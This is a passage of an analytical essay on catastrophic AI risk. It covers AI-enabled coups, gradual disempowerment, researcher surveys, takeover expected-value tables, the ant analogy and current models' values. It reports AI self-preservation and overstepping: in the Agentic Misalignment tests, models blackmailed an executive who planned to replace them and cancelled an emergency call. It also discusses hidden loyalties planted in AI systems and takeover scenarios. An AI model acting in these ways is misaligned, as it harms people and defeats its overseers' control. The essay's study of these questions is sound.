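The next danger arises even if AI systems do exactly what they are told. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power (Effective Altruism Forum summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*). Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders.

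1. Rulers need many people to cooperate, and this limits what they can do.
2. AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategy and cyber attack could do the work of those people.
3. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone.
4. Somebody could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other institutions then adopt.
5. A few people could have access to the most dangerous capabilities when nobody else does.
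6. Any of these three situations could let a small group take power without broad support, even in an established democracy.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power using AI. In the first, a military coup, the plotters use AI within the existing armed forces for their own purposes. In the second, a private group builds its own robotic army. In the third, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office, which requires no violence.

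The strongest objection is that the victims would have AI too. A general who asks for robot soldiers loyal to himself must hide that loyalty from a defence ministry, a parliament and rival services, which would all have capable AI systems to look for it. Several companies and countries are building advanced AI, and none of them wants to lose power in someone else's coup. This objection is strong when AI improves slowly but weaker in an intelligence explosion, because a company a few months ahead could have far better systems than everyone else, and the systems that the others use to check for hidden loyalties might already have such loyalties themselves.

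The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe require AI that obeys its commanders, whereas the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares warn of would come from AI that does not. Better methods of control should therefore reduce the risk of extinction while making coups easier, unless society also decides who may give the orders. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticize policies that restrict advanced AI to a few trusted developers, which they think would concentrate power. The two dangers can also occur together, since plotters might seize a country and then lose it to their AI. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' LessWrong post, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI to carry it out and can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check.

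How long such a regime lasted would matter as much as how it began. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the army split or the economy failed. A regime with machine soldiers and workers would be less vulnerable to a split army or a failing economy, so a coup of this kind belongs among the lasting catastrophes.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without a seizure of power, hostile AI or even a single dramatic advance in ability. They base this argument on an explanation of why economies, governments and cultures serve people.

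1. These systems serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because the systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards every company and government that makes the substitution, and punishes those that hold back.
4. As the systems come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
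5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing the law, for instance, and so weaken the protection that voters would have had.
6. People could end up permanently unable to influence their own future, and perhaps unable to survive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could kill people. Companies use AI widely, and workers lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. This is an extreme version of the fall in wages covered in the discussion of poverty. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, describes the process as already under way, telling the L.A. Times that "we are handing over more and more power to it."

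States funded by oil revenue give some support to the fourth premise, because governments that don't need taxes from their citizens have often listened to those citizens less. But these states still need people to run and defend them, so the comparison covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This assumption is the weakest part of the case for these scenarios, because a slow loss gives people time to notice it. At first they would still have votes, savings and jobs to strike from, and they could tax the machines' owners or ban automation in the police and courts. If AI systems serve their users faithfully, every citizen could also have a tireless adviser and lobbyist.

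Kulveit and colleagues can answer that each step benefits whoever takes it, and that a country which refuses may fall behind its rivals. Climate change shows that people can understand a slow danger for decades and still do too little about it. But governments have a stronger motive to act when voters are losing their incomes. The outcome is therefore not automatic, though people may have only a short time when they both see the problem and have the power to fix it.

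An intelligence explosion would leave less time to respond. But gradual disempowerment could also follow from slow progress in AI, so much of that risk belongs in the baseline too, and only the additional risk counts against the explosion.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth survey and lists 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents for the earlier three.

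For one question, respondents imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the 2016 survey, from the best outcome to the worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each median is calculated separately, so the five need not match any one respondent's answers. The median for the worst outcome was again 5% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Subjugation and mass suffering presumably fall into the same category as extinction, so the question doesn't provide a separate estimate for each.

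The surveys since 2022 also ask directly for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts asked researchers this in the fourth time-series survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

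The mean estimate rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%, which suggests a modest increase in concern. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but many people answer such questions with round numbers like these, and a small change in opinion can move the middle respondent from one to the other.

The difference between the median and the mean matters in an expected-value calculation. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use 14%, because the one-in-ten chance of near-certain disaster contributes 9.5 of those 14 percentage points. But the mean gives a few careless or extreme answers a great deal of influence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70% even without the top and bottom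 5%.

The wording of survey questions changes the answers, sometimes illogically. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome through a failure to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The inconsistency may arise because different people answered the two questions. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the wording (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts takes a more favourable view in its *FAQ*, pointing out that four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%.

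Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive. In the fourth survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz found similar contradictions in the 2023 answers and called some of them absurd.

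The sample is also self-selected, since about one in ten of those invited replied. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, on a slightly different question, among people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Most AI researchers, though expert in building AI, have no special knowledge of coups, epidemics or how institutions decay.

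In the fourth survey, 46% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, while around 70% had that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Tyranny could justify concern without being catastrophic, so these figures don't show that it is the more likely catastrophe. They do suggest that an assessment covering only misaligned AI leaves out a danger that more researchers worry about.

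Assessing an intelligence explosion requires the chance of catastrophe if one happens, which none of these figures gives exactly. The main survey question covers all future AI. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of an explosion at 50%, and believes that the catastrophe would come only through an explosion. That researcher's estimate of the risk if an explosion happens is then 20%. In the 2016 survey, half of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, so some of the low estimates may reflect doubt that an explosion will happen rather than confidence that it would be safe.

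Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll that asked directly about self-improving AI. Thirty per cent of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found this somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's overall long-term effect to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad. The poll had only 103 respondents, so these shares are rough.

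### Forecasting panels and what the numbers can show

Forecasters who have a good record on other questions tend to be less worried than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting shorter-term events, exchanged arguments and estimated the risks to humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century as about 3%, which was the AI experts' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate was roughly ten times lower. Discussion did not close the gap, and in a later project by the institute, sceptics and worried participants still disagreed after spending between 25 and 100 hours each on the question.

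A superforecaster's record is good evidence that their election forecasts are reliable, but much weaker evidence that their extinction forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions its panels made in April and May 2026 about how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours, and anyone will be able to check them in January. Nobody will be able to score forecasts of human extinction this way, because forecasts of 1% and 20% will both seem right as long as humans survive.

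Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction from AI has neither a record of past cases nor an established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the percentages as guesses, despite their apparent precision. This is a good reason not to build policy on the difference between 8% and 12%, but it doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero, which would be a much bolder guess.

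Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems if they copy one another. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. Nearly nine in ten answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates, in which case they provide no new evidence. Many people who say 10% may also be repeating published estimates.

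The surveys do establish that serious concern is common among people who know the technology. They also give a plausible range of probabilities for testing any weighing of the benefits against the risks. An assessment depends on the exact probability, which nobody knows, if its verdict changes at 12%, but not if it reaches the same verdict at 1% and at 20%.

### Splitting a 20% chance of takeover

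Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion carries a 20% chance that AI takes control from people. Worlds without a takeover are worth 900 on average, a little below the earlier 1,000 because disease may end while poverty continues. A takeover could lead to extinction, worth 0; subjugation, worth 200; or survival, worth 600, in which machines rule but let people live much as they like. The baseline, slow progress, is worth 760.

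| Kind of takeover expected | Extinction | Subjugation | Survival | Expected value | Highest takeover risk at which the explosion still matches the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly extinction | 16% | 3% | 1% | 732 | 17% |
| Half subjugation | 5% | 10% | 5% | 770 | 22% |
| Mostly survival | 2% | 4% | 14% | 812 | 32% |

The chance of takeover is the same in every row, yet the explosion is worse than the baseline in the first row and better in the other two. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 18% and expects extinction should oppose the explosion, while someone who puts it at 30% and expects survival should favour it. If we compared only their probabilities of takeover, we would wrongly conclude that the second person is more worried.

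Valuing subjugation at −200, as in the opening example, lowers the middle row from 770 to 730, below the baseline of 760. The totals should also include coups by people, which happen in worlds where AI has not taken over. Moving five percentage points from those worlds to a human-led tyranny worth 200 lowers every total by 35, which again puts the middle row below the baseline. If slow progress carried the same risk of a coup, the baseline would fall too and the comparison would hardly change.

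Lasting mass suffering changes the totals more than any other outcome of equal probability. If we value it at −10,000 and shift one percentage point of each row's extinction risk to it, every total falls by 100. Even the most hopeful row then falls to 712, well below the baseline.

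## Testing the comparison with ants and bacteria

How bad an AI takeover would be depends on what the machines would then do with people. Many writers address this by comparing people with ants. The best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in answers to questions from the public that appear in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if an anthill stands where the reservoir will be, it is "too bad for the ants". The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reports that Hawking used the passage again in his last writings. Max Tegmark, also a physicist, tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

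The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

As an argument, the comparison has two premises and a conclusion.

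1. People harm ants without malice, because ants do not figure in their plans.
2. A superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to ants.
3. So a superintelligence would harm people without malice.

The words "stand to" could refer to a gap in intelligence, a gap in power or a lack of concern. People are much cleverer and stronger than ants, but those differences alone don't explain why the engineer floods the anthill. She floods it because she doesn't care enough about the ants to move them. The argument therefore works only if a superintelligence would lack concern for people, and that doesn't follow from great intelligence alone.

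### How people treat other species

People are mostly indifferent to ants. Biologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person, but nobody counts how many die under new roads and houses. This supports Hawking's description, since people seldom count losses that don't matter to them. Ants remain plentiful partly because towns and roads cover only about 1% of the world's habitable land, not because people are kind to them. If a machine economy needed the whole surface of the planet, people would have no such unused land to live on.

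Other species matter to people because they are useful. Farmers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them chickens, and livestock outweigh all wild mammals by about ten to one. Beekeepers look after roughly 100 million hives. Being useful has saved chickens and cattle from extinction but not from confinement and early death, so the human equivalent would be subjugation. Gut bacteria fare better than livestock. Each person carries tens of trillions of them, feeds them without trying, and gets help with digestion in return. But people will take an antibiotic to cure an infection even though it kills many of these bacteria.

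Humans do try to wipe out some dangerous microbes. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it, and WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a cattle virus, was declared eradicated in 2011. Health agencies also tried to eradicate yaws, a disfiguring skin infection caused by bacteria, but no campaign has yet eradicated a bacterial disease. These campaigns are the closest parallel to a superintelligence that kills people because they might threaten it. Like the flooding of the anthill, they required no hatred, but the killing was deliberate.

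People also protect species that are of little use to them. About 17% of the world's land lies in protected areas. German law protects wood ants, and when builders want the ground under a nest, trained volunteers can get permission to move the colony. Hawking's engineer could have had the anthill moved too. But protection often fails, and more than a quarter of the species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature has assessed are threatened with extinction.

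The claim about ants is broadly true, but the strong do not always treat the weak that way. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues from this variety that a catastrophe from AI is unlikely, because powerful agents with conflicting goals very often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. But a survey of living species leaves out those that people have already exterminated, such as the dodo. People can also ignore most plankton because they have had no use for the whole ocean. If they found one, their indifference to plankton would do much more harm.

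### Where people differ from ants

Writers who compare people with animals choose different animals. Chalmers uses a mouse, Hawking uses snails, and *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) uses a worm. People poison mice in kitchens, breed them by the million for laboratories and buy them as pets for their children, so the same gap in intelligence is compatible with all three kinds of treatment.

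People differ from ants in some encouraging ways. Engineers build AI systems, train them on human writing and can test them before connecting them to anything important, whereas ants did not build or train humans. People can also object, bargain and explain what hurts them.

But people might build a rival superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, whereas no ant colony could build a rival to the human race. A superintelligence might therefore not think it safe to forget about people the way the engineer forgets about the ants.

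### Why people do not trade with ants

Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with humanity instead of robbing it. Others often reply, "We don't trade with ants," assuming that ants have nothing to offer. Grace (2023) thinks ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive pests off crops, look for leaks behind walls, or leave the kitchen when asked.

Grace also estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. She calculates that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs, so the colony could clean its floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States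 costs around $35 an hour.

On these figures both sides would gain, and Grace concludes that the trade doesn't happen because people can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell the ants what the job is or promise them sugar for doing it, and ants may lack the memory to keep their side of a bargain. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle. Even a very simple message can create a gain from trade. If people could warn ants to leave a house, they would be spared the trouble of killing them.

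Grace admits that the comparison is less comforting in another respect. Ants can do things that people can't, but AI systems may eventually do everything that people can, so people could be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people.

Dogs are a harder case for Grace's argument, because people communicate with dogs fairly well. A sheepdog understands commands and rewards and does valuable work, yet the farmer doesn't negotiate with it. He gives it food and affection in return and decides everything else himself. People also bred dogs from wolves to be more cooperative, which got them more of what they wanted without having to offer better terms. Grace could answer that dogs can't understand a contract, and that people would bargain with dogs that could. Perhaps they would, but people have enslaved other people who could talk and bargain, so communication makes trade possible but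 doesn't ensure that it's more profitable than force.

The economic principle of comparative advantage is a more general argument that trade should continue despite a large gap in ability. Suppose an AI is a thousand times better than people at mathematics but only ten times better at gardening. Both sides gain if the AI does the mathematics and people do the gardening. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky points out that the principle assumes the weaker party will continue to exist. It implies that the AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but the AI might gain even more by taking their land.

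Suppose a piece of land feeds people who produce $1 million of goods a year, but could instead power machines that produce $10 million. An AI that cannot take the land should trade with the people on it, but one that can take it would gain at least $9 million a year more by doing so than by trading. Something like this happened when motors replaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

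Thompson (2025) reaches a more hopeful result with an economic model of a superintelligence that wants wealth. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much any one AI can take from them. If they can't, the AI that rules them benefits from everything they produce, so it taxes them instead of ruining them. Looting a farm yields one harvest, while taking half its crop for ten years yields five. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people may pay for what it wants, because they can otherwise refuse to produce more.

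These incentives depend on human work being worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the land and energy people use. As with wages, that may be true only while robots are scarce, so trade may protect people only temporarily.

### If ants could give the orders

Suppose instead that the AI wants to serve people and they can tell it what to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tests this case by reversing the comparison. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants themselves would put it. Seven short "memoirs" by these humans describe the results of different rules.

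| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and kill anteaters, but never study disease, and colonies die out |
| Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them, and some ants die |
| Study anything, but help only in familiar ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
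| Give information but not act | They point out food, but cannot explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal drug |
| Change anything except the anthill and its surroundings | They put whole planets to work defending ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood more | A council argues about ants' wishes and sends some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light |

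The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms, because they have no concept of a farm. Tight rules prevent such surprises but give up most of the benefit. There may be no correct way to apply the last rule, even though it looks the most generous. An ant that understood physics would be so different from a real ant that the council might learn nothing from its wishes about what real ants want.

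The memoirs about the fungus bear on the hope that superintelligence will end disease. An AI that is allowed to act only in ways people understand might find a cure and be unable to use it. But the comparison is too pessimistic here, because people can judge many things they could not have invented. A patient who knows no chemistry can tell that a drug has cured her, and regulators can count how many patients recover. Conitzer considers whether people, with effort and help, could follow a superintelligence well enough to take part in its decisions. He sees no reason to be confident that they could, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Yet they use quantum physics very successfully. People would have the most difficulty judging choices with no agreed test of success, such as what sort of beings they should become.

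### Would slight concern be enough?

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would kill them for several independent reasons.

Living things contain energy that the AI could use. The rest of the universe contains far more, but the AI could use both. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze whether or not the AI wanted anything from the Earth. Soares repeats the warning about a rival superintelligence, and adds that killing people could be easier than watching them forever. Trade wouldn't save people either, because the AI could turn their matter into a better trading partner. He thinks cows survive partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow into something more useful.

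He agrees that an AI that cared about people would spare them, just as horses still exist because some people like having them around. But he believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objects that Soares never says how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that it would increase the AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow that growth by about a month. During that month, the expansion of the universe would carry a few distant galaxies out of reach.

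Write c for the cost of sparing people and v for the value the AI places on their survival, both as shares of everything it could otherwise gain. Leaving other motives aside, the AI spares people if

v > c.

Christiano estimates that c is between one trillionth and one billionth. One trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on almost any cause, including respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. When c is this small, even a very weak preference for or against people outweighs the resources. Soares's argument is sound for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but it has little bearing on one that cares slightly.

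Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. AI systems at war with one another might kill people because they need to grow quickly or seize resources to avoid losing. A fairly weak AI might kill people to win control, or carry out threats to make them surrender. Others might dislike people or want the Earth for some special purpose. In several of these cases the killing would be deliberate, so the comparison with a flooded anthill doesn't fit.

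Soares replies that an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something like people, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them instead of leaving them alone. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their own tastes, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals. In another essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that such distortions are to be expected because human kindness depends on many details of how it evolved, and a very different mind would probably fill in those details differently. This is a better argument than the one about energy, because it applies even when sparing people takes almost no resources.

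Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that preserving the Earth would cost less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might cost a trillionth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or expect payment from others who do, such as aliens it meets later. He first puts the chance that such a slight motive fails to save them at 20%, which leaves

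0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that slight motives exist and are enough. They could fail if the AI is impatient. If a month's delay costs it 1% of what it values, c is ten million times as large as a billionth, and slight concern no longer helps.

Greenblatt then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AI systems whose goals include killing people. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

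A commenter on the post puts the chance that AI would care even slightly about people at only 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. The commenter argues that engineers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good objection, because takeovers would happen mainly where training had gone wrong. But training can go wrong without failing completely, just as many human usurpers have cared more about power than about other people's lives without wanting everyone dead.

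*John Clark Levin's Shortform* disagrees with Greenblatt in another way. Levin thinks people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die as passive victims of industrial growth unless the AI disarmed them almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

### Does intelligence bring concern for others?

Whether a superintelligence would care about people depends partly on an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. According to the Oxford University Press essay, followers of Hume sharply distinguish beliefs from desires. Beliefs aim to fit the world, and better reasoning can correct them. On Hume's view, as Chalmers presents it, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

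If Kant is right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would presumably be benign, although they might reject values that their makers tried to give them. Chalmers sees several ways this could fail. For example, intelligence might grow without rationality, or Kant might mean a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

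The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Hume's side its modern form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal could be, for instance, to make more paper clips. Hawking accepted much the same view.

The thesis implies that a superintelligence need not be kind, but it does not show that one would probably be indifferent. Engineers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals, so forecasting what a superintelligence would value requires evidence about training.

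In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for danger relies on two meanings of "intelligence". An intelligence explosion requires general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for a narrower ability, skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. The usual reply is that being able to question a goal doesn't give an AI a reason to change it. An AI built to make paper clips would judge that goal by its own standards, and might approve of it.

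Human experience doesn't settle the matter, because knowledge seems to make concern for animals easier without guaranteeing it. People have learned a great deal about how animals feel, and many countries have passed laws against cruelty, but factory farming has expanded over the same period. Entomologists understand ants better than anyone and often become fond of them, but still kill them for study.

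Conitzer thinks a key question is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them, so leaving decisions to it might seem safer, though it might not do what it discovers to be right. The facts might also not favour people. Conitzer asks whether people would accept their own gradual extinction if it turned out to be right for some kind of lizard to fill the universe. Kant's view is therefore more reassuring about the objective value of the future than about its value for people now alive.

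### What current models seem to value

Engineers train today's language models on human writing and then reward them for helpful and harmless behaviour, so the models start much closer to human values than an arbitrary mind would. Tests published in 2025 suggest that this training has only partly worked.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated what values would explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and some models appeared to value themselves above some people. Forced choices can exaggerate such differences, because a model with no preference still has to choose, and a slight bias in wording can then look like a moral view. But the choices do not suggest complete indifference to people,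 since they treated human lives as valuable, though very unequally.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' attitudes to animals. The models recognised statements that discriminate against animals but seldom condemned them, and often made excuses for harm to farmed animals. When forced to choose, they saved one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the researchers described an animal as having greater mental capacities than the human, the models tended to favour the animal. This pattern should worry anyone troubled by the ant comparison, because a rule that puts people above pigs for being cleverer would also put a superintelligence above people.

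A model's actions may also differ from what it says about lives. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models the job of managing email at an invented company. In one test, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more contrived test, many models cancelled an emergency call and left an executive to die. The models had been trained not to harm people, but under pressure other aims outweighed that training. Their actions were directed at a particular person, which again makes them unlike the engineer at the dam.

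Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and none of those models was close to superintelligence. The results fit Christiano's picture of messy preferences, which include some concern for people, better than total indifference. We can't tell from them whether that concern would survive many generations of AI designing AI, or whether people would recognise it as concern.

### Why the comparison gives no probability

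Hawking's example is enough to show that harm doesn't require hatred, so machines' lack of malice doesn't by itself make us safe. But the example doesn't show how likely the harm is. Different cases suggest different outcomes. Ants on a building site suggest that people would die by accident, smallpox suggests deliberate extermination, chickens suggest a long captivity, and German wood ants suggest a careful move to another site. The comparison provides no rule for choosing among these cases, and none of them bears on whether AI would take control in the first place.

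The choice can still decide whether an intelligence explosion comes out better than slow progress. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover matches the middle case in the earlier example of a 20% chance of takeover, where the explosion came out slightly better. If every takeover ended in extinction, as Soares's argument about an indifferent AI implies, the explosion would be worth 0.8 × 900 = 720, against 760 for slow progress. Even the middle case overstates the explosion's value, because Greenblatt also expects about a third of people to die in the takeovers that humanity survives.

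Greenblatt doubts that disagreements of this size should change what anyone does, because a takeover would ruin most of humanity's long-run future even if everyone lived through it. That is reasonable for someone who mainly values what humanity could achieve over billions of years, but a mother who mainly wants her children to live would care a great deal whether extinction was nearly certain or had a 25% chance.

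## Deciding whose good counts: present people, future people, animals and machines

The mother who wants her children to live and the person who cares about humanity's next billion years can agree on every fact and still disagree about whose good counts. Someone else might object that both have left out chickens and other animals, or that machines could one day matter more than all of them. Deciding whose good counts can change the verdict on an intelligence explosion even when every probability stays the same.

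### Present people and future people

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Derek Parfit's wording of the idea, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson's, that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". The narrowest version counts only people now alive. On an impersonal view, it doesn't matter who has the good lives. Under total utilitarianism, the best-known impersonal theory, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing across everyone who will ever live.

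*The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes a test by Parfit that separates the two views. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it also ends everything humanity might have become. If only people now alive count, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and it seems they do. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that researchers gave members of the British public a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80%. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater loss.

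A war that wipes out humanity kills people and also prevents future lives, so it is hard to tell which of the two people are reacting to. Jonathan Glover's "infertility pill" thought experiment removes the killing. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) gives a version with numbers. If everyone takes the pill, the wellbeing of each living person rises from 8 to 10, but nobody will ever have a child again. If many people refuse, the present generation stays at 8, and a great many future people live at 10. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse, and that the reason must lie in what it does to the people who never exist. Someone who counts only the living has to recommend the pill, because it makes each of them better off.

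Roberts defends a more careful kind of neutrality. She considers a third child she could have had, who would have been very happy and harmed nobody. She believes that having the child would have made the world neither better nor worse, and few parents feel they did wrong by stopping at two. This is because, in her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The happy child who is never born misses a good life, but that loss doesn't count against a world in which the child never exists. A miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, so its suffering counts in full.

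Under this rule, the prospect of a galaxy full of happy people in the distant future is no reason to favour an intelligence explosion, but the prospect of their being tormented is a strong reason against it.

Simple neutrality also leads to a contradiction. Suppose creating a child with a wellbeing of 5 is neutral, and so is creating the same child with a wellbeing of 10. Each outcome is then exactly as good as having no child, so the two are equally good, even though the second is better for the child. John Broome made a similar argument against neutrality. Roberts therefore limits her version to cases where no available outcome would be better for the added people.

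The main argument against person-affecting views is the nonidentity problem. Who gets born depends on which sperm meets which egg, so a slight delay in conception would usually produce a different child. Large policies therefore change who exists. In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves later generations much worse off. If it had conserved the resources, other people would have been born instead. The later generations have lives worth living, so the choice isn't worse for them, and a person-affecting view seems to imply that it wasn't wrong.

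An intelligence explosion would change who is born. Suppose it leads to a world in 2150 where machines dictate how people live, but those people are still glad to be alive. Without the explosion, none of them would have existed. On a person-affecting view, it is then hard to explain why their subjugation counts against the explosion at all.

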